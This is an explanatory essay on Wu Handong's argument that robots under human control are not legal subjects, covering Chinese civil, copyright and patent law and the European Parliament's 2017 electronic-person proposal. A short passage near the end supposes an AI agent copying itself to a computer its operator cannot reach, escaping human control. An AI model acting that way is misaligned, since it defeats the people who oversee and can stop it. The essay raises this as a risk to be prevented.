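# Wu Handong's position against legal personhood for artificial intelligence

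## Legal subjects, legal objects and the dispute over robots in 2017

Wu Handong, a Chinese scholar of intellectual property law, argued in 2017 that robots controlled by people or organisations do not qualify as independent legal subjects.

Wu made the argument in an article on how law and government should respond to artificial intelligence. In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, a survey of the debate on the legal personality of intelligent robots, Sun Zhanli (2018) called it the "control view" and listed it among ten positions scholars had taken. Some of the others supported personhood. A committee of the European Parliament had proposed that the most autonomous robots become "electronic persons", and several Chinese scholars wanted to give AI a limited personhood of its own. All of them used terms from private law, most of which are much older than computers.

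### Subjects, objects and two capacities

A legal subject has rights and duties. A legal object is a thing that subjects own, use or deal in, and it has no rights or duties itself. When a bank lends a couple the money for a flat, the bank and the couple are subjects and the flat is an object. Legal personhood is the status of being a subject. It does not depend on ability, since a newborn baby has it and, in most legal systems, a trained guide dog does not.

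Lawyers in the Chinese tradition split the status of legal subject into two capacities. *被害者視角* (2021), an article on whether criminal law should protect AI, gives the usual account, in which a legal subject normally has both the capacity for rights and the capacity to act. The capacity for rights is the ability to hold rights and duties. The capacity to act is the ability to change one's own legal position through one's own decisions, such as signing a contract. A person can have the first without the second. For example, a baby who inherits a house owns it immediately but cannot sell it, so a guardian has to act for the child. Under Chinese law, a child under eight has no capacity to act but has the same capacity for rights as any adult.

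This matters for robots because the abilities that impressed people in 2017 were nearly all abilities to act. Software could already place orders and accept offers without human supervision, but a machine that can conclude a purchase does not thereby own what it bought. American law had already addressed this point in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law for the states, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a record without human review. Sun notes that the Act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies, trusts and government bodies, but not electronic agents.

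A legal subject also does not have to be human. A company has no body or mind of its own, but once its founders have registered it, it can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue and be sued. The law treats what its directors and staff do in its name as the company's own acts. Lawyers call this a legal fiction, a rule that treats something as what it is not, for a practical purpose. Medieval canon law, for example, treated a monastery as a person so that it could have property although its monks had taken vows of poverty. In a modern company, the fiction also means that the company itself owes its debts, and its shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested.

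*被害者視角* describes the traditional view of legal subjects as centred on humans, since even companies are groups of people. The article also gives cases that are hard to fit into this view. In 1979 the American federal judge Samuel King ordered Hawaii to end grazing on the volcano Mauna Kea within two years, in a suit that named a bird, the palila, as plaintiff. In March 2017 New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. A legislature can evidently make almost anything a legal subject if it has a reason to, so it is a weak argument to say that a robot cannot be one. It is harder to say what anyone would gain from making it one.

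### A delivery robot and a parked car

Suppose a courier company's delivery robot scrapes a parked car on a street in Wuhan, and the repair costs 5,000 yuan. Such an accident was already plausible in 2017, when the retailer JD.com and the courier SF Express began trials of drone delivery. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a robot named Xiaopang ("Little Fatty") had malfunctioned, smashed the glass of an exhibition stand without any instruction, and left one person injured. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, an article on the challenges that AI poses to civil law, uses that incident to ask who should pay.

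If the robot is an object, the car's owner has to claim from a person or a company. Wang Liming cites two statutes then in force, the Product Quality Law and the Tort Liability Law, and would hold whoever created or manages the robot liable, depending on the facts. The manufacturer may have fitted bad brakes, or the courier company may have sent the robot out with a sensor it knew to be broken. He concedes that it can be difficult to establish who is liable. A robot runs on its own algorithms, and several firms may have worked on the software. The car's owner may never learn whose code was at fault, but every possible defendant is an existing legal subject.

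If the robot is a legal subject, it can owe the 5,000 yuan itself. The car's owner then has one obvious defendant and doesn't need to trace the history of the software. But the robot can pay only if it has money, and Wang Liming asks where its assets would come from. Somebody would have to endow it or insure it. If nobody did, the courier company might respond as a shareholder would, by saying that the debt belongs to someone else, and the car's owner would have a judgment against a robot with no money. Personhood could therefore leave the victim better or worse off, depending on how the robot is funded. Compensation can also be funded without personhood. For driverless cars, Wang proposes compulsory liability insurance, which works just as well if the car remains a legal object.

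The robot's legal status also matters when someone damages the robot. If a careless driver reverses into it, the courier company can claim the cost of repair as long as the robot is a legal object, and so property. A robot that was a legal subject would have its own claim, and somebody would have to decide who brings the claim and what the robot may do with the money. Wang Liming reports that by 2018 criminal lawyers in China were already discussing whether destroying another person's robot would count as intentional homicide or as intentional damage to property.

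### The subjects that Chinese civil law recognises

Chinese civil law governs relations between natural persons, juridical persons and unincorporated organisations. Chinese lawyers call these parties civil subjects. They are listed in Article 2 of the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2017. Article 2 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, has the same list.

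Natural persons are human beings, from birth to death. A juridical person, under Article 57 of both statutes, is an organisation that has the capacity for rights and the capacity to act, and that independently holds rights and bears duties. The category includes companies, foundations and public bodies. Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships and sole proprietorships, are not juridical persons but may do business in their own names. If their property does not cover their debts, the people who founded or funded them must pay the rest. Chinese law therefore already had a kind of subject with incomplete independence, similar to what scholars have proposed for machines.

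Robots are not on the list. Wu's wording follows it closely, since the sentence that Sun quotes describes the civil subjects who control robots as "natural persons" and "collectives of natural persons". The list was also new. The General Provisions took effect on 1 October 2017, while the rest of the Civil Code was still being drafted, so Chinese scholars had an unusual chance to make proposals about robots that the Code could include. Wang Liming urged the drafters to take AI into account throughout, but advised them to keep to the traditional theory of legal subjects for the time being. The finished Code added no new category of subject.

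### Why the question arose in 2017

AI had been in the news since March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. By March 2017, a commentary in *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报, 2017) had called for a clear standard on whether AI can be a legal subject, and for definite rights and duties for its developers, operators and users.

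On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan is about research and industry, but a section on law near the end calls for research on civil and criminal responsibility, a system of traceability and accountability, and early rules on autonomous driving and service robots. The plan also calls for some first regulations by 2020 and the beginnings of a body of AI law by 2025.

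That section contains a phrase that caught the attention of legal scholars but that English readers can easily miss. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy, the government is to "clarify the main body of AI" and the related rights, obligations and responsibilities. *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), an English version from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, has "Clarify the legalities of AI". The Chinese words are 人工智能法律主体, and 法律主体 is the ordinary term for a legal subject, so a closer rendering would be "clarify the legal subject of AI".

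The phrase is ambiguous even in Chinese. It may mean that the state should settle whether, or in what form, AI is a legal subject, or that it should settle which legal subjects are responsible for AI. The second reading fits the words just before the phrase, which are about tracing harm and holding someone to account. Chinese supporters of an electronic-person status quoted the phrase to support their case. It gives them little support, because an instruction to clarify a matter leaves the outcome open, and a development plan does not amend the civil law.

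The plan certainly encouraged people to write. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a polemic against the quality of Chinese legal scholarship on AI, observes that publications in her own field, criminal law, grew explosively from 2017, and suggests that the plan's policy signal may have been the cause. She considers much of the output a bubble, with authors attaching "AI" to a branch of law more or less at will and working on false problems. The large number of papers on robot personhood in these years is therefore some evidence of what the state had marked as a priority, but weaker evidence of how pressing the problem was in the courts.

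The dispute gained publicity on 25 October 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. It was the first country to grant a robot citizenship. In *AI development carries inherent legal risks*, a comment piece published in *China Daily* four weeks later, Wang Shujun (2017) began his legal discussion with the announcement and asked whether a robot should count as a "machine" or a "human being". He also asked whether the machine alone is responsible when a driverless car, a drone or a nursing robot hurts someone, or whether its designer, developer, owner and user are.

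Citizenship is a bond between a person and a state, so granting it to a robot seems to presuppose that the robot is a person. That made the announcement striking, but one government's gesture towards one machine gave lawyers elsewhere no argument they could use, and it had no effect on Chinese law. Wu's article very likely appeared before anyone had heard of Sophia's citizenship, since it was in the fifth of that year's six issues of the journal *法律科学* (*Science of Law*). Wang Liming writes that the episode pushed Chinese legal scholars to think further about the status of AI, which is about right, since they had already begun to do so.

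### Wu Handong and intellectual property law

Wu was already a senior figure in Chinese intellectual property law when he took up the subject. He teaches at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in Wuhan and became its president in 2000, according to the biographical database China Vitae, which describes his research as divided between civil law and intellectual property and highlights his work on the fair use of copyright material. *The 22nd Nanhu Forum* (2026), the university's April 2026 news report on its intellectual property conference, lists him as a senior professor and honorary director of the university's Intellectual Property Research Center.

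Wu's influence reached well beyond the university. According to *Intellectual Property Dreamcatcher*, an admiring 2014 profile on the website of CNIPA, the national intellectual property office, he lectured the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on intellectual property protection in May 2006. He was among the first to propose a national intellectual property strategy, and he helped revise the patent, trademark and copyright laws. Legislators had already received drafts from him when he wrote about robots.

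The question arose early in his field because copyright starts from an author. A court can nearly always find a person or company to hold liable for a road accident, whatever it thinks of the machine, but if a poem has no human author, there may be no copyright to own. In May 2017 a Chinese publisher brought out *阳光失了玻璃窗*, a volume of poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, priced at nearly 50 yuan. Microsoft had earlier posted Xiaoice's verse on Chinese websites under 27 pen names, and Sun reports that readers did not notice the poets were not human. He adds that Microsoft, the publisher and the public all regarded Xiaoice as the author, but that it could not hold the copyright because it had no legal personality.

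The book was nonetheless on sale, which raised the legal question of who held the rights to it. Wang Liming thought they should go to the robot's owner for now. He left open whether a machine whose creative abilities matched or exceeded those of humans might one day hold the rights itself.

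## Wu Handong's argument that robots under human control are not legal subjects

Wu Handong's argument about robot personhood rests on who controls the robot. His central claim, which Sun quotes from *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* ("Institutional arrangements and legal regulation in the age of artificial intelligence"), is that robots controlled by civil subjects are "not yet sufficient to obtain independent subject status".

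Wu argues that civil subjects are human beings and the organisations they form, and that robots work under the control of one or the other. To conclude that robots are not legal subjects, Wu must also assume that whatever works under a subject's control has no standing apart from that subject, though Wu's sentence does not state this.

The weakest step in the argument is the unstated assumption that something under another's control cannot be a legal subject. Parents control a newborn baby far more closely than a courier company controls its robot, yet the baby is a legal subject, as is a company controlled by its parent company. Control therefore cannot be a general test of who is a legal subject. It makes better sense as a reason not to create a new legal subject, because the person or company that already controls the robot can own what it earns and pay for what it breaks.

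### Whether an uncontrolled robot could qualify

Sun also inferred from Wu's sentence that a robot might obtain independent status if no civil subject controlled it. He therefore distinguished the control view from the tool view, which holds that AI is by nature an instrument and can never be a subject. He placed Hao Tiechuan under the tool view, along with Zheng Ge, who thought robot personhood superfluous because humans bear the final liability anyway.

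In January 2018, Hao compared AI to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of the novel *Journey to the West*, and human beings to the Buddha and the monk Tang Sanzang. He argued that AI is an instrument of labour because people make it and can destroy it. Sun reports five grounds: AI is an extension of human ability under human control, with no capacity for rights or capacity to act of its own; it lacks the dialectical reasoning that the rule of law requires; it cannot apply legal principles or vague rules, so it cannot handle hard or novel cases; it cannot tell whether evidence is true; and it cannot bargain flexibly enough to mediate a dispute.

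Four of those grounds are about how well AI does a lawyer's job, which has little to do with being a legal subject, since a baby is a legal subject and cannot weigh evidence. They also described the software of early 2018, and language models have since made most of them out of date. Hao's comparison holds up better. In the novel, the Monkey King is far stronger than the monk, but the monk still controls him with a golden band around his head and a spell that tightens it. Hao and Wu both rely on human control, but Hao took control to follow from what AI is, while Wu's sentence presents it as a condition that robots happen to meet.

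Wu's wording only partly supports Sun's inference. The adverb 尚 ("yet" or "still") shows that Wu was not ruling out personhood for good, but it does not show that a robot would qualify once it was free of human control. Similarly, a learner driver who needs supervision is not yet ready to drive alone, and removing the instructor would not make the learner ready. Wu gives human control as one fact that counts against robots, but does not say in this sentence what would count in their favour.

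Sun considered "autonomous consciousness" and the ability to express intentions necessary for legal personhood. He expected the tool view, the control view and a legal fiction to apply in turn as machines developed, which makes the control view a stage on the way to personhood. But this scheme is Sun's, and Wu's sentence does not mention consciousness.

### Control in Wu's wider programme

Wu's policy proposals also count against the idea that a robot would gain legal status by escaping human control. In Sun's summary, Wu saw AI as a source of risk that called for preventive conduct and institutions able to respond. He wanted a system of governance in which safety was the central value of the law, ethics led the social norms, and technology and law together controlled the risks. He proposed that China issue a national development strategy as soon as possible, then draw up an ethics charter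 for robots in good time, and pass a dedicated robot statute when conditions were right.

The denial of personhood fits this programme well. An ethics charter must be addressed to those who can be expected to follow it, and regulators enforcing a statute on risk must have someone to inspect, fine or order to recall a machine. As long as robots are objects, these are their makers, owners and users. A robot that no one controlled would be the accident the programme is meant to prevent, and a government that put safety first would try to regain control of it before anyone discussed its rights. Wu's position is therefore best read as leaving the future open without promising personhood to robots that escape human control.

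The tool view can also support the same kind of regulation. Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控*, started from the principle that AI is a tool and a legal object, and proposed dividing its applications into those the law leaves free, those it restricts and those it bans. The two views led to much the same law for the robots of 2017. They differ only over machines that did not exist then and may still not exist.

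### Patents, copyright and the Xiaomi draft

Wu also returned to intellectual property in his work on AI, where the question is whether a machine can be an inventor or an author. In 2018 he published an article with Zhang Ping and Zhang Xiaojin on the challenges of AI to intellectual property protection. Zhang Yang's *论人工智能发明可专利性的法律标准* (2020) cites it for the concerns that patents on AI inventions would make the patent system more expensive to run and would disrupt competition. Wu and his co-authors also expected AI to produce technical solutions that people might be unable to understand.

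In *人工智能时代科技伦理的专利法回应*, Liu Xin (2025) cites Wu's 2019 article on patents to support the point that inventions generated without human intervention or control depart from patent law's assumption of a human inventor. "Control" has a different meaning here. A machine can produce an invention without anyone directing the steps, while a company still owns the machine, pays for the electricity and can turn it off. Wu's 2017 sentence can remain true of such a machine only if "control" means the company's power over it.

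*中国におけるAI 生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察* (Li, 2023), a Japanese-language study of Chinese law on AI-generated works, cites Wu's 2020 article on copyright for the idea of a statutory licence. The licence, whose parties are all existing legal subjects, would let developers train AI on protected works without permission as long as they paid for them.

Wu's sentence about control reappeared, without his name, in comments that the electronics company Xiaomi sent to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. *WIPO 意见反馈问题整理*, an undated working draft that ends by asking colleagues to add to the plan, repeats that robots under the control of civil subjects do not yet qualify for independent status. It adds that intellectual property law can treat robots only as human tools, that is, as objects. According to the draft, it remains to be seen whether "super-strong" AI will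 change the range of civil subjects, but in the present age of weak AI the law should not disturb the foundations of the system. Weak AI here means AI confined to particular tasks, while strong AI has general abilities at or above the human level.

These additions may well be Wu's, but the link is not proved. If they are his, he accepted the tool view for the present and explicitly left the question of strong AI open. The Xiaomi draft also says that if AI matures, the imaginary expert whom patent examiners use to judge whether an invention is obvious should have ordinary skill in all technical fields, not just one. The compilers credit this to an unnamed scholar. Zhang Yang has nearly the same sentence and cites Wu's 2019 article for it, so the compilers had very probably read that article or something that drew on it. But they mixed in other scholars' views and their own, and Zhang's citation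 covers only the sentence about the expert.

The same caution applies to a later passage in the Xiaomi draft, which says the law might someday recognise a robot as an inventor at most, with the patent still going to humans. Another argument appears to be the company's own. If people label pictures of dogs as cats, the program they train will identify dogs as cats, so its decisions result from human guidance. If the program were a legal person, its trainers could impose whatever they liked on it and leave it solely liable.

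### Authors and inventors in Chinese law by 2026

China has not accepted a machine as an inventor. *人工智能与发明人资格*, a survey of national laws by the WIPO secretariat (2026), reports that China's implementing rules for the Patent Law define an inventor as a person who has made a creative contribution to the substantive features of an invention. In trial guidelines of December 2024, the Chinese patent office, CNIPA, required inventors to be natural persons, reasoning that AI systems cannot at present hold rights as civil subjects. This reasoning rests on civil law and, like Wu's, is limited to the present.

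In the best-known test, Stephen Thaler applied for patents in 18 countries, starting in 2018, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. Liu writes that China refused the application, as Britain and the United States did, because patent law assumes a human inventor. He cites British and American judgments but no Chinese decision, and the WIPO secretariat's chapter on DABUS has no entry for China. This makes China's reasoning harder to check than the outcome.

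Chinese courts have had more to decide in copyright law. In a dispute between the Beijing law firm Feilin and the search company Baidu, the court found some originality in a computer-generated text but denied that it was a work, because a work needs a human creator. A court in Nanshan, Shenzhen, ruled differently in a case brought by Tencent. On 20 August 2018 Tencent's program Dreamwriter wrote a stock market report in about two minutes, and another company copied it the same day, including the notice that a robot had written it. According to Li, the judges first compared the text with existing works and found a minimum of originality, then examined how it was produced. Tencent's team had chosen the data, trigger conditions, template and sample text. Nobody intervened during the two minutes, but the court held that the program did not run of its own will and that its automatic operation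 reflected the team's earlier choices. The court treated the report as a work made under a company's direction, gave Tencent the copyright and ordered the copier to pay 1,500 yuan.

The ruling concerns control as much as copyright. The judges accepted that people can exercise control in advance, by setting up a program, and need not be present when it runs. In their view, counting only the two minutes would make the program the creator, contrary to the facts.

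Later courts have looked for the same kind of human choice when people use image generators. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. It added that the model could not be an author under Chinese law. In a case reported in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright in pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs made with Midjourney, because the claimant could not show enough creative input of her own. When a court finds too little human choice, the picture has no copyright and the machine gains no rights.

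Shi Guanbin (2018), in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, argued that copyright in a robot's output does not depend on whether the robot is a legal subject. If the robot is not a legal subject, the law can treat the output as the indirect creation of the owner who controls it. This approach is workable for copyright and close to what the court did for Tencent.

Patent law is harder to reconcile with this argument, because controlling a machine does not make someone an inventor. The Chinese rules exclude people who only organised the work or supplied the equipment. Suppose a chemist types one line and an AI system works for two days and finds a new compound. The chemist's company controls the system throughout, but it is doubtful whether the chemist has made a creative contribution, so the invention may have no inventor. In practice an applicant can name a human, and Zhang Yang notes that nothing in the application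 shows whether a person or an AI made the invention. Liu would require inventions that come from AI to be labelled, and would award the patent to one of the people behind the system, such as the creator of the algorithm or the provider of the data. This solves the problem of the missing inventor without making the machine a legal subject, so the problem is a weaker argument for personhood than it first appears.

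### Control over a driverless taxi

If human control means control over each action, driverless taxis are already outside human control. In 2026 they carry paying passengers in Chinese and American cities, though no one on board steers and no remote operator approves each lane change. When a cyclist swerves, the software controls whether the taxi brakes, and its engineers could not have predicted exactly what it would do.

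The operating company, however, owns or leases the taxi. It decides where and when the taxi runs, changes its software, and can take it out of service. If control means these powers, the taxi is as much under control as any delivery van. Wu must have meant something like this, since he counted collectives among the controllers, and a company rarely controls anything by directing its every movement. Under the other meaning, Sun's inference would also have the odd result of making every working driverless taxi a candidate for personhood, even though a company can scrap it at any time.

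Different parties may own, deploy and be able to stop the same system. A bank may own a self-driving taxi and lease it to an operator, while a software firm writes the updates and a passenger has a button that stops the car. All of them are civil subjects, so the taxi is still an object on Wu's argument, but an injured cyclist cannot work out which of them to sue from the idea of "control" alone. That requires rules on product defects, operation and insurance. Even someone who can stop the car may be unable to do so in time to prevent a collision, and the operator may still have to pay.

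Even quite simple software can escape human control completely. In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself across thousands of computers on the early internet, and he could not call it back. A US court convicted him. The fact that no one controlled the program was not a reason to treat it as a legal subject. There would have to be some further reason, such as the program having interests of its own, or a practical benefit to the people who deal with it from treating it as a legal subject.

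### An argument made for weak AI

The Chinese texts of these years usually assumed that AI was weak. Shi made this a premise of the whole discussion and thought that strong AI, if it came, would be like an encounter with extraterrestrials and beyond the reach of existing law. The speech-technology company iFLYTEK, in its comments to WIPO, expected weak AI to last for a long time. It opposed recognizing AI as an inventor because every AI ultimately has an operator, and wanted the rights to go to the operator or the operator's employer. It expected that strong AI would really innovate and might even operate other AI.

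The description no longer fits the AI agents of 2026, which are not confined to particular tasks. The same model can write software, draft a contract and plan an experiment, and it can work for hours without anyone reviewing each step. One agent can also direct others, as iFLYTEK foresaw. The WIPO secretariat's survey, dated August 2026, still describes all existing AI as narrow and calls invention by a fully autonomous system inconceivable. Those passages are poor evidence of what AI can do now, because they date from the version prepared for a meeting in October 2023, and later updates covered only national laws and the DABUS cases.

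AI can therefore no longer be denied personhood on the ground that it is weak, unless "strong" means self-aware, as it does in the WIPO survey. This does not affect Wu's argument from control, because ability and control are separate matters. If a company sets a hundred agents to work under a coordinating agent, the company still pays for the computers and can shut them down. A longer chain of machines makes it harder to see what is happening and to prove afterwards whose instruction caused the harm, but the chain still leads back to a civil subject.

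It is now less certain that humans always have real power to stop an agent. A company may have a switch but not know that it needs to use it, or an agent may copy itself to a computer that the company cannot reach. In the first case, the company still has control in law, and the sensible demand is that it watch its agents better. In the second, Wu's condition is no longer met, and his "not yet" does not settle the agent's status. Under his programme, the first steps would still be to find and stop the agent and to hold liable whoever let it loose.

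## The European Parliament's electronic-person proposal

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons". With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament's request did not create any law, and no robot in the EU has ever had this status.

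### From the draft of 2016 to the resolution of 2017

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, which met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 (Manko, 2017). Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission* (2016), dated 31 May. The committee approved an amended text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (European Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*).

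The full European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), by a large majority on 16 February. EU Reporter (2017) gave the result as 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, while Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

The text had become more cautious along the way:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
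|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | A possibility "in the long run"; responsibility for damage, with no mention of rights |
| Compensation fund | Could also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services | Pays for damage that insurance does not cover |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | The more autonomy, the less responsibility for other parties | The more autonomy, the more responsibility for the robot's trainer |
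| Basis of liability | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault | The Commission chooses between strict liability and liability for whoever can best manage the risk |
| Human control | No general requirement | Humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times" |

The change on autonomy matters most. Under the draft, the people behind a robot would have been less liable as it became more autonomous, and an electronic person could have taken on the remaining liability. Parliament reversed the rule and added that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human. That removed much of the need for an electronic person, but the option stayed in the text.

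Some Chinese accounts attributed the proposal to the European Commission and stressed special rights for robots, such as copyright. The Commission received the request but did not write it. The phrase about specific rights comes from the draft, and Parliament dropped it before voting. On copyright, the draft asked only for criteria for deciding when a work produced by a computer or robot is an "own intellectual creation", the EU's test for protection. It did not propose that the robot own the work. The committee's explanatory statement of January 2017 still mentioned these criteria, although the committee had removed them from its recommendations for the new law, which may have added to the confusion. Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, lists an amendment to another committee's opinion that would have declared that robots cannot be authors.

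### The options in paragraph 59

Parliament wanted a directive on civil liability for robots. In paragraph 59, it asked the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" when assessing the effects of such a law, and listed six.

If the courier company's robot scraped the parked car in Lyon instead of Wuhan, a compulsory insurance scheme would require the robot's maker or owner to have a policy, and the insurer would pay for the repair. If the robot was uninsured, a compensation fund would pay. Makers, programmers, owners and users might have their liability limited if they contributed to a fund or jointly bought insurance. The Commission was also to consider whether all robots should share one fund or each category should have its own, and whether contributors should pay once or regularly. The car's owner could use the robot's number in an EU register to look up its fund, the fund's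 limits and its contributors. The electronic person was the last option on the list that the Commission was to consider.

The other five options together provide registration, a separate pot of money and a limit on what backers can lose, which is much of what a company provides. Electronic personhood would also make the robot itself owe the debt, and perhaps let it be a party to contracts. The recommendations Parliament attached for the directive include compulsory insurance, a back-up fund and a register, but not electronic personhood.

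EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) reported that the industry body Insurance Europe also objected to a blanket insurance obligation on the day of the vote, arguing that compulsory insurance works only under certain market conditions, such as the availability of enough claims data. This was a fair point in 2017, when there had been few robot accidents from which to calculate a premium. But it does not support creating electronic persons, because deciding how much money each one needed would require the same data.

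### Harm that is nobody's fault

The strongest case for a new legal subject is based on machines that learn. The European Parliament argued that the existing rules worked when a victim could trace the harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that keeps learning after it is sold may behave in ways no one foresaw.

The robot in Lyon might have left the factory with sound software and then learned, over six months on the streets, to save time by passing closer and closer to parked cars. Its maker might answer that the defect did not exist when the robot was sold, which was a defence under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. The courier company might show that it had maintained the robot properly and had no warning. The car's owner would then have no one to hold liable for the damaged door, even though the courier company profits from the robot. If the robot were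 an electronic person with its own fund, the fund could pay the owner without any inquiry into fault. Parliament saw a similar gap in contract law, where machines were beginning to choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude agreements.

The example is a good argument for liability without fault, but not for making the robot liable. A legislature can require the courier company to pay whenever its robot causes damage, and Parliament noted that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable. Autonomy makes fault harder to prove, but it doesn't change who owns the robot or earns money from it.

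A robot with no identifiable owner is a harder case. Someone might anonymously release a trading program that pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency account. Its victims would have no company to sue. Electronic personhood probably wouldn't help them, because an anonymous programmer is unlikely to register the program as an electronic person or pay into its fund. A general compensation fund would help them more.

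### The experts' open letter of 2018

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics told the Commission in an open letter that creating an electronic person would be "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", Euronews (2018) reported. They came from 14 countries, according to Gizmodo. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the letter because she feared that the Commission's forthcoming AI strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) described the resolution as proposing that the EU adopt legal personality for robots, which goes further than the resolution's request to study it. By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), a law blog at Utrecht University.

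The signatories objected on technical grounds that Parliament overestimated what robots could do. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint of "a superficial understanding" of robots' unpredictability and capacity to learn. This objection is much weaker now, since driverless taxis and AI agents do much of what Parliament had in mind.

The signatories rejected three models for a robot's legal status, on grounds that do not depend on the state of technology. A status modelled on natural persons might give robots human rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. A juridical person has human beings who represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reported from the letter. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee.

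The human-rights objection does not apply to the proposal, because a legal subject need not have the rights of a human being, and Parliament had by then removed even the mention of "specific rights". The comparison with companies is a stronger objection. Someone has to receive the car owner's claim, instruct a lawyer and release the money. If a human administrator does all this for the robot, the arrangement is very close to a small company whose main asset is a robot, which Europeans can already set up.

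### Chesterman's practical and inherent reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, distinguishes between instrumental and inherent reasons for legal personhood. Instrumental reasons are practical. The law treats a company as a person, for example, because this is useful to people. Inherent reasons concern what the entity is. A newborn baby is a legal person because it is human, whether or not its status is convenient for anyone.

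Parliament's reasons were practical. The draft hinted at a moral reason when it mentioned that robots might one day become self-aware, but Parliament dropped this from the resolution too. The electronic person therefore has to be judged by whether it would leave victims and the public better off than the alternatives would.

Chesterman thinks they would not. He argues that the status would move responsibility away from existing legal persons and encourage them to transfer risks to electronic ones. Companies also shield their investors, but the law allows this to encourage investment, and it has safeguards. A company must usually show its limited liability in its name, for example with "Ltd", and courts can hold the people behind it liable if they abuse it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, also shares Wang Liming's concern about robots without assets, and calls the liability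 of a driverless car that owns nothing "an empty formality".

A compulsory minimum fund would partly answer this. But if the car's fund holds €100,000 and a crash causes injuries costing €2 million, either the victims bear most of the loss or someone else must pay the difference. Parliament had insisted that, except for damage to property, victims should not receive less merely because a non-human agent had harmed them. To meet that requirement, the law would need a human, a company or an insurer to pay what the electronic person could not, and the victims could just as well claim from them directly.

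It is also unclear what would count as one electronic person. Chesterman points out that AI systems differ by degree and may be distributed across many machines. If 500 delivery robots run on the same model and learn from each other's journeys, the legislature would have to decide whether they are one debtor or 500. A company's entry in the register establishes that it is one legal person. A register of robots could do the same, but the choice between one entry and 500 would be arbitrary and would determine how much money each victim could recover.

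*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and reassemble for particular problems. On this view, Parliament's electronic person was a very small bundle with one main duty, to pay for damage, though even this duty required a right to own money.

### Where Parliament and Wu differed

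Although Parliament and Wu reached different conclusions, both wanted humans to control robots, and Parliament accepted that for the time being a human had to be responsible. It defined autonomy as a robot's ability to make decisions and carry them out independently of external control, and called this autonomy purely technological. A robot can be autonomous in that sense and still be under its owner's control, which is what matters for Wu's argument.

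Insurance and compensation funds are also compatible with Wu's position, because existing legal subjects pay for them. Parliament and Wu disagreed about whether increasing autonomy could be a reason to make the robot itself liable for compensation. Parliament wanted the Commission to study this as a long-term option. Wu thought that robots under human control did not yet qualify, and his safety programme gave governments a reason to maintain that control.

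### European liability law since 2017

The Commission did not have to follow Parliament's request, but had to give reasons if it refused. The Parliament Magazine reported that the Commission's early position was that EU legislation on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that it was examining whether this legislation needed adjustment. On 25 April 2018 the Commission published the AI strategy that Nevejans had worried about, which did not propose creating an electronic person. In November 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because existing persons could be held responsible for the harm.

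Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic persons in 2020. In April, a draft report on AI and intellectual property opposed giving AI any kind of personality, as Chesterman notes. On 20 October, Parliament adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI, which stated that legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary because someone had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that caused the harm. The resolution kept the earlier idea of insurance, proposing compulsory cover and strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses.

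In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, neither of which made AI a legal subject. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue people whose fault led an AI system to cause harm, by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

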